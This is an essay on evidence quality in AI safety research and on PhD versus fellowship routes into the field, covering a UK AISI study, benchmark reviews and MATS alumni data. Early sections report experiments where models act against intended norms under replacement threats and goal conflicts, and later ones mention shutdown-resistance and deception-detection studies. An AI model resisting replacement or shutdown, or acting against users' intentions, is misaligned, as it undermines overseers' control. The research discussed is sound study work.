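AISI also tried to improve on the research its own staff had criticized. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis after seeing the results. They measured how 12 features of a situation affected "unsanctioned" behavior, meaning actions that broke norms or went against what people intended.

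They called six of the features strategic because these would matter to a system working out how to achieve its goals. The strategic features included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, and whether people would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to consult people or act independently. The team randomized each feature independently, so every feature served as a control for the rest. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments.

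To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the probability of unsanctioned behavior, b is a starting level for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one feature. The effects multiply the odds, p / (1 − p), instead of adding percentage points. This matters for rare behavior, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, goal conflict and explicit goals each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, which would turn a rate of 10% into about 14%.

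The hardest problem was that the models almost never misbehaved in the first versions of the environments. The researchers had to revise the scenarios until the models misbehaved, which can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in each of 20 versions of a threatening scenario, with or without the threat. A researcher runs each version 20 times and keeps the one with the most misbehavior. There is about a 79% chance that at least one version reaches 15% or more by luck. If the researcher then removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back toward 5%, and it will look as if the threat had caused the misbehavior.

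Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To reduce it, they tested each revision on random combinations of the 12 features and on randomly chosen models, so they weren't tuning the scenarios to misbehavior under a threat in particular. They think this protects their comparisons between features, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the scenarios typical of ordinary use.

Strategic and other features mattered about equally, with strategic features accounting for 30% to 70% of the explained behavior in most models. This split depends partly on which features the researchers chose. Whether misbehavior would achieve anything had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence against the idea that models choose such actions mainly for their consequences, although they had made the usefulness of misbehavior less obvious than the threats and conflicts.

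The study is far more careful than the anecdotes, but it has the same weakness as ten variants of ten scenarios. Its 11 environments come from about six basic situations, such as an assistant sorting messages or a filter checking for spam. More than 600,000 samples can show very precisely what happens in those situations, but they provide much less evidence about new ones. The team found it hard to invent situations in which all 12 features made sense, which limited the number of really different environments. The team considered this a major limit on the strength of its evidence.

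AISI also had trouble interpreting its results. Its public summary says they support claims that earlier examples of bad behavior were "in part indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper says more cautiously that the study provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about misalignment. In one environment, a user asked for an email opposing a purchase, and not sending it counted as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first when their goals conflicted with the user's. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might well be harmless, but someone who read only the summary could easily imagine something more sinister.

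### The same faults in published machine learning

These faults are not rare in published machine learning, much of which comes from universities, and this suggests that doctoral training does not reliably prevent them. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 AI benchmarks, most of them widely used. For 14 of them, the developers neither ran the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. The average score for reporting significance was 5.62 out of 15, barely above the 5 points given for mentioning the issue without doing anything about it.

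MMLU, a set of exam questions that nearly every AI company once used to advertise its models, got the lowest overall score. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the few professors who work mainly on alignment, co-wrote it. The overall score also covers documentation and maintenance, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the statistics were poor, but good supervision evidently didn't guarantee good practice in everything the reviewers checked.

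Older reviews found similar problems. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) examined 49 papers that used machine learning to predict software defects and found demonstrable errors in 22. Seven papers had statistical errors and 16 reported inconsistent counts of right and wrong predictions; one had both. *NIPS* (2018), a review of machine learning papers, found that none of the papers with confidence intervals explained or cited the mathematics behind them. These reviews are several years old, and the one on software covers a narrow field, so they can't show how common such problems are in machine learning in 2026.

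Some researchers know they should repeat runs but can't afford to. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do machine learning research, states in its checklist that it doesn't report error bars or other information about statistical significance because repeating full training runs was unaffordable. If one run costs $20,000, five seeds cost $100,000, more than most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals. A shortage of money could therefore explain some of the gaps Gleave noticed in independent work, but not missing confidence intervals for tests of a finished model, since calculating those often takes only the number of failures, the number of trials and a line of code.

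These reviews show that a PhD is not enough to prevent these problems. A PhD may still help, since none of the reviews compares authors with and without one. Even if 14 of 24 academic benchmarks lack error bars, the share among independent researchers could be much higher.

A fair test would collect safety papers of the same type and on similar topics, then have reviewers check each for baselines, repeated runs and intervals without knowing who wrote it. If 60% of papers by authors with doctorates reported intervals, compared with 40% of the others, the study would need about 100 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also record who mentored the authors and how large their computing budgets were, because the effects of a good mentor or a large budget could otherwise look like effects of the doctorate. Nobody seems to have run such a study,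 so Gleave's claim remains an experienced researcher's impression. It is plausible, particularly for people working alone, who have no colleague to ask them for more runs.

### Learning the habits outside a university

Written guides can teach the formulas. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) showed how to apply standard statistics to tests of language models, including tests with groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues later found that these methods, including Miller's adjustment for related questions, gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and they published free software that produces better ones. Bowyer was funded by a British center for doctoral training, so this correction came from a university. AISI has its own package, HiBayES, which Järviniemi and colleagues used. Researchers can now copy a suitable method without knowing how to derive it,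 but they still have to notice when, for example, their hundred scenarios are variations on only ten.

Nanda's advice is mainly about skepticism. In *My research process*, he guesses that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't skeptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. He recommends specific habits because he doesn't think telling people to try harder to be skeptical helps much. He suggests that researchers ask whether a result was more likely under their favorite explanation or another one, and assume that the truth is probably something they haven't thought of yet. He also recommends choosing individual examples at random, unless the aim is only to prove that something exists.

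In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Nanda suggests that people learning on their own list the flaws in a result and the other possible explanations for it, then turn each into an experiment. He also warns that nobody will believe a paper that lacks the baselines everyone in the field expects. Beginners can't easily guess what those are, and the only method he offers for learning experimental design is experience, helped by studying clever experiments in good papers. When he started supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

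Courses provide some of that practice. ARENA, the engineering program in London, devoted a week of its summer 2026 course to evaluating language models and had recently added a chapter on alignment science. *New ARENA material* describes one- or two-day exercises, several of which have students reproduce published safety research, including Apollo's work on detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Students who reproduce an experiment have to make every choice that the paper mentions only briefly, and can see which ones change the result.

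BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week project from a December 2025 course, in which a participant set out to reproduce Palisade's shutdown experiment after reading DeepMind's reply. A week is too short for a thorough study, but the dispute makes a good first exercise because it offers two rival explanations and a published set of controls.

Applying the same doubt to one's own new result is harder, since nobody has published a rebuttal yet. Nanda suggests asking a mentor or another researcher for alternative explanations, or a language model if nobody is available. Because models tend to give flattering answers, he advises telling the model that the work is someone else's and seems wrong.

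## What is known about the later work of program alumni and PhD graduates

A direct way to compare the routes into AI safety is to follow people for several years and see what they do. MATS has published more of this information than most programs, but nobody seems to have published anything similar about people who took a PhD to work on safety.

### The 2024 alumni survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing independent alignment research, bringing the total in alignment or control work to 78%.

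If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them didn't answer. The 78% corresponds to 56 people. The share among all alumni depends on what the other 85 were doing:

lowest possible share = 56 / 157 ≈ 36%

highest possible share = (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%

The usual formula gives a much narrower 95% interval of 68% to 87%, but that interval is valid only if the 72 respondents were a random sample. People whose careers in the field had gone well were probably more willing to respond. If those who didn't respond were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the true share would be about 57%.

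The 56 alumni counted in the headline figure include 35 who had a job or internship and 21 who worked independently, typically on grants or savings. If only jobs and internships count, the figure for all alumni could be anywhere from 22% to 76%. One alum wrote that working on short-term grants had proved too stressful, and another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed, so some of the 21 may have had to find other funding or work.

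Few respondents had moved into making AI more capable. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person, after removing two people who had not finished any of the four programs and two who answered late. Including the late responses, three alumni of those programs chose this category. MATS lists one on Anthropic's pretraining team, one doing both alignment and pretraining there, and one at a startup incubator.

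The survey also found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, so this figure can't be compared with a doctoral student's list of conference papers. Most respondents (78%) said their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but only 8% said MATS had made it much better. Respondents can't easily know what they would have written without the program, and "possibly" is a weak claim.

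Alumni who started organizations also differed in how much credit they gave the program. One said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founders of Timaeus, another research organization, thought that a similar agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, had also done a PhD, so both MATS and doctoral training can be credited in part for Apollo.

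MATS has since published a figure close to the one from 2024. In January 2026, Ryan Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that 80% of the program's 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. He added that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants, which most people wouldn't call a permanent job. In its announcement for autumn 2026, MATS gives the 80% figure only for people who graduated before 2025, and says 10% of them had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active.

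*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, treats these numbers cautiously. An outside count covering several fellowships also came to about 80%, but its compiler warned that it might be unreliable. The reviewer expects the true share across all such programs to be no higher, and perhaps lower for short or remote ones. MATS is unusually prestigious, which helps its alumni get jobs.

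### Publications by cohort

In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni again, and 123 people chose to answer. The results appear in the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, dated May 10, 2026 and hosted outside MATS's domain. Its working notes suggest that an AI coding tool helped produce it. Some of its written summaries contradict its tables, so the figures here come from the tables.

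MATS could match 106 of the 123 respondents to a cohort from summer 2023 or later. The table below combines people who did only the main program with those who stayed for the extension.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | Any publication | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
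| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The newest MATS fellows had hardly had time to publish, so their lower paper counts don't show that the program got worse as it grew. When the survey went out, the summer 2025 fellows were still in the program or had just finished its main phase, while alumni from winter 2023–24 had had well over a year. A paper can take months to write, and conference review takes several more. A fair table would count each cohort's papers after the same interval, such as 18 months from the first day of the program.

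Differences in who responded probably also make the older cohorts look better. Someone who left the field in 2024 has little reason to answer a MATS survey in 2025, while someone who joined the program two months before the survey probably still reads its messages. Only 10 of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 cohort responded, compared with 33 of the 98 in the summer 2025 cohort. Even if those 10 were a random sample, a perfect publication record among them would be consistent with a true publication rate as low as 72%, by the Wilson method. Small numbers may also explain why the summer 2023 cohort did worse than the next one despite having had more time to publish.

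According to the summary, alumni mostly credited MATS with connections and credentials, and less often with improving their skills. In the table, however, the most common answer was increased research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The last three together might support the summary, but the same person could choose several answers, so the numbers can't simply be added.

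The employer columns are unusable. They list all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension as working at leading AI companies, and 17 of the same 18 as working at AI safety organizations, when most of them should still have been MATS fellows. Someone may have counted a mentor's employer as the fellow's own, or miscoded the answers.

### Predicting how fellows will do

MATS also asks mentors to rate their fellows, so its data can show whether people with more education do better in the program. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages each fellow's ratings for skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, then tests whether application features predict the average. These features include level of education, a coding test and a count of relevant experience. For the two later cohorts, they also include reviewers'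 scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation.

The usual measure of success is R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average rating)

R² is 1 when every prediction is exactly right and 0 when the predictions are no better than giving every fellow the average rating. The square root of 1 − R² is the typical error as a fraction of the typical error from guessing the average.

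| Cohort | Fellows | R² | Error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 0.08 | 96% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.34 | 81% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 55 | 0.26 | 86% |

The accompanying text says that applications explain less than 25% of the variation, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. But even these figures are probably too high, because a model with many predictors and few people will fit some of the noise. A standard correction is

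adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of fellows and k the number of predictors. If the first model had five predictors and the later two had nine, which is how the description reads, the adjusted values are about −0.01, 0.23 and 0.12. For winter 2024–25, the application would then have been no better than guessing.

Education alone can't explain more than all the predictors together, so it was at most a weak guide to mentors' ratings. This doesn't show that a PhD is useless, mainly because MATS had already selected the fellows. Applicants without a doctorate had to impress the mentors in some other way, perhaps with good papers or an excellent work test. Fellows with and without doctorates may therefore be about equally able, even if doctorates made a large difference among all applicants.

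Selection also weakens a correlation by making people more alike. If the correlation between a predictor and later performance is r among all applicants, and the predictor varies only u times as much among those accepted, the correlation among the accepted is roughly

u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a predictor's correlation with later outcomes (r) is 0.6 among all applicants, and that its standard deviation among those accepted is 0.4 times its standard deviation among all applicants (u = 0.4). Its R² is then 0.36 among all applicants but only 0.08 among those accepted. A predictor with a low R² among fellows could therefore still be quite useful for choosing between applicants.

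The regression could also attribute some of a PhD's benefit to publications. Doctoral students usually publish papers, and the publication score was the most consistent signal across cohorts, though it wasn't strong in all of them. If a PhD helps people partly by getting them to finish papers, controlling for publications will reduce the estimated effect of education. The samples were also small. Kidd said that about 15% of fellows already had a PhD, which would be only eight or nine people out of 57.

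Mentor ratings are a limited measure of performance. MATS found that a single factor, something like a general impression of the fellow, accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation across the four ratings. Mentors who like a fellow's research seem to rate everything else highly too. The ratings also cover a few months of work on a project that the mentor often chose, so they can't show who will be leading research ten years later, which Gleave thinks is what a PhD should prepare people to do.

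Kidd's impression is that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average, and he thinks many people should stay in academia and get a PhD. He has seen hundreds of fellows, including how they did after the program. But people can have research experience without a doctorate, for example from two years as a research assistant.

### Researchers with doctorates

Evidence on PhD graduates consists mostly of counts of who has a degree. Three of the researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher* had left a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on it. The interviewers warned that their sample was not random. A reader checked the websites and profiles of three nonprofits and found that a much lower share of their research staff had at least started a PhD: one in eight at Redwood Research, five in eleven at the Machine Intelligence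 Research Institute, and half at the Alignment Research Center. The organizations were small, and the count for Redwood left out recent hires.

Of the most prominent research leads, Kidd named Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Evan Hubinger as having developed original research agendas without a PhD. Both had first spent years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among people who thought about alignment full-time. Kidd thought most others who had started new lines of research, such as Alex Turner, had done long scientific PhDs. If he is right, the people who skipped the doctorate still had a long apprenticeship, which a three-month program can't provide.

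Such examples can show that a PhD isn't necessary, but not that it makes no difference. Estimating the difference would require knowing how many people tried each route. Suppose 20 research leads have doctorates and 10 don't. If 400 people took doctorates hoping to lead safety research and 100 tried without one, the success rate would be 5% with a doctorate and 10% without. Nobody seems to know the real numbers.

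The authorship of influential papers is just as hard to interpret. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper, had six authors, including two doctoral students, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, and Chris Olah, who had no university degree. It could count as a success for the PhD, for people without one, or for the Google research group where several of the six worked. MATS reports that its participants have coauthored more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations, or roughly 60 per paper. A few highly cited papers can greatly raise such an average, and some of the credit belongs to mentors and other coauthors with doctorates.

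Some of the credit for program fellows' later work also belongs to their earlier degrees. In the 2024 survey, 20% of respondents had a PhD and another 40% had a master's degree. The funder chose the Open Phil AI Fellows for their academic excellence, so their published careers can't be taken as typical of PhD students in general.

### What employers look for

Employers have worked with people from both routes, so their opinions should be informative. In interviews in late 2025, MATS found that employers were persuaded most by having worked with a candidate or by a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. These counted for more than credentials, job interviews or even publications, because organizations short of senior staff feared hiring someone who would need a lot of help.

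This helps explain why short programs place people well, but it also makes job placement a poor measure of training. A MATS fellow leaves with a reference from a safety researcher whom the employer may know personally. An equally good PhD graduate whose supervisor works on computer vision may need much longer to find a safety job. Comparing only employment a year after each program would make the fellow seem better trained, when they mainly had better contacts. Doctoral students can narrow the gap by finding an external mentor, as Tomasz Korbak did.

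Employers want candidates to show independence, but the usual evidence for it is weak. Some employers suggested a four-week work trial, which could screen four or five times as many people as a full fellowship but would produce less research. Others wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A doctorate gives employers a much longer record to judge, but the record is useful only if someone they trust has watched the work closely.

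In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, based on interviews from 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that the necessary skills usually take years to develop. Because MATS's main phase lasted only ten weeks, they said, the program depended heavily on finding people who already had most of those skills. They thought it more reliable to select applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from the beginning. If so, alumni's achievements are mainly evidence about their earlier education and jobs, including any PhD study.

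The same interviews were initially meant to test the claim that the field's main shortage is research leadership. Gleave's case for the PhD partly depends on this claim, but Yams and colleagues found it only partly true. It applied mostly to medium-sized organizations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original research ideas. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team said that the team needed managers most, and that a recent major paper would have been impossible without research engineers. A PhD doesn't necessarily teach students to manage others, although senior students often get some practice with junior ones.

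Neither a PhD nor a training program is the usual preparation for some jobs. The later interviews describe employees at AI companies who turn safety research into product features. These employees have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these positions with engineers they already employ. Candidates usually need years in industry, and an extra paper won't help them much.

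*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion about seniority. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, but finds a shortage of experienced researchers who could mentor them. This shortage favors longer training, though not necessarily a PhD, since five years in a company's safety team might produce a better mentor. The review also cautions that most of its information comes from a few people and organizations, especially Kidd and MATS. MATS runs a training program and has an interest in the answer, though several of its findings are unflattering to short programs.

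None of this evidence compares similar people who took different routes. The surveys have no comparison group, the regressions include only people who got into MATS, and the employers described whom they wanted to hire. Nobody seems to have published a matched comparison of PhD graduates and program alumni in AI safety.

### How to make a fair comparison

A good study would recruit people who, in the same year, had offers from both a PhD program and either a short program or a safety employer. People with only one kind of offer differ in ways that probably affect their later work. The autumn 2026 MATS applicant who gave up a master's place at Carnegie Mellon faced a similar choice, though with a shorter degree.

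The researchers would record each person's publications, degrees, test scores, subject, age, country and contacts in AI safety before they started. They would match each person who chose the PhD with a similar person who didn't. They should also ask how soon people expect very advanced AI, because those who expect it within a few years are more likely to avoid a long degree and may also choose different research topics. Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how well someone copes with working alone.

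Lotteries among applicants would be more convincing where programs are willing to hold them. Kidd has said that many of the people MATS rejects are already very proficient researchers or engineers. For summer 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, and it could have drawn lots among those who seemed equally good. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff on its automated score would be less useful, because applicants just above it almost never got a place. A lottery would measure the effect of MATS compared with whatever the losers did instead. Comparing MATS directly with a PhD would still require studying people who had offers from both.

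Comparisons of later work should follow people from the day they choose between a short program and a PhD. Suppose two people choose in 2027, and one finishes a short program that year while the other finishes a PhD in 2032. Comparing them two years after each finishes would compare work from 2029 with work from 2034 and ignore what the first person did in between. It would also leave out everyone who quit the PhD. People who leave should still be counted in the group they first chose, because applicants need to know the chance of not finishing.

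Ten years of follow-up would be long enough, with results reported at three, six and ten years. At three years, program alumni would probably be ahead, since many American doctoral students would have only recently finished their courses. At six years, the typical American doctoral student in computing would have just graduated. The ten-year results would show who had become a research lead and who was still carrying out other people's ideas.

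The main outcome should be the quality of the research. Each participant could submit their three best pieces of work, and safety researchers would judge them without knowing the author's route. One judge isn't enough, given how little the researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed. If the correlation between two judges is r, the reliability of the average of m judges is

m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If any two judges' scores correlate at 0.2, averaging the scores of four judges gives a reliability of 0.5, and averaging those of ten gives about 0.7. Other reviewers could check the experiments for baselines, repeated runs and confidence intervals, as in the test of Gleave's claim. The study should also record whether participants choose their own research questions, how many people they have trained, whether anyone uses their results, and whether they have left the field or moved to making AI more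 capable.

Many people will do both, and the study must decide in advance how to count them. Counting MATS fellows with doctorates only as program alumni would credit MATS with their earlier training, while leaving them out would remove some of its most experienced fellows. The main comparison should keep people in the group they first chose, even if they later switch or add the other route. A further analysis could separate the effects:

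outcome = a + b × PhD + c × program + d × (PhD × program)

PhD and program are each 1 for people who took that route and 0 for those who didn't. The effect of a PhD alone is b, the effect of a program alone is c, and d is how much more or less doing both is worth than the two effects added together. The study should also record which came first, since a fellow who joins a program before a doctorate may mainly gain a better idea of which supervisor to choose.

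If 30% of one group and 20% of the other became research leads, the study would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Thousands of people finish fellowships each year, so that group would be easy to fill. The doctoral group would be harder to fill, because few doctoral students work on safety and fewer still turned down a program to do so. Several universities and programs would have to recruit together for a few years.

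The answer might also come too late, since a study that began in 2027 would report its final results in 2037 or later. A faster study could use old applications. MATS, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute presumably still have records of people who applied between 2018 and 2022, many of whom must have considered both a PhD and other routes. Those people have already had four to eight years to produce work. Researchers could match applicants who had achieved similar things when they applied, then look up their later work, even for those who never answer surveys. The organizations would need to share these records while protecting applicants' privacy.
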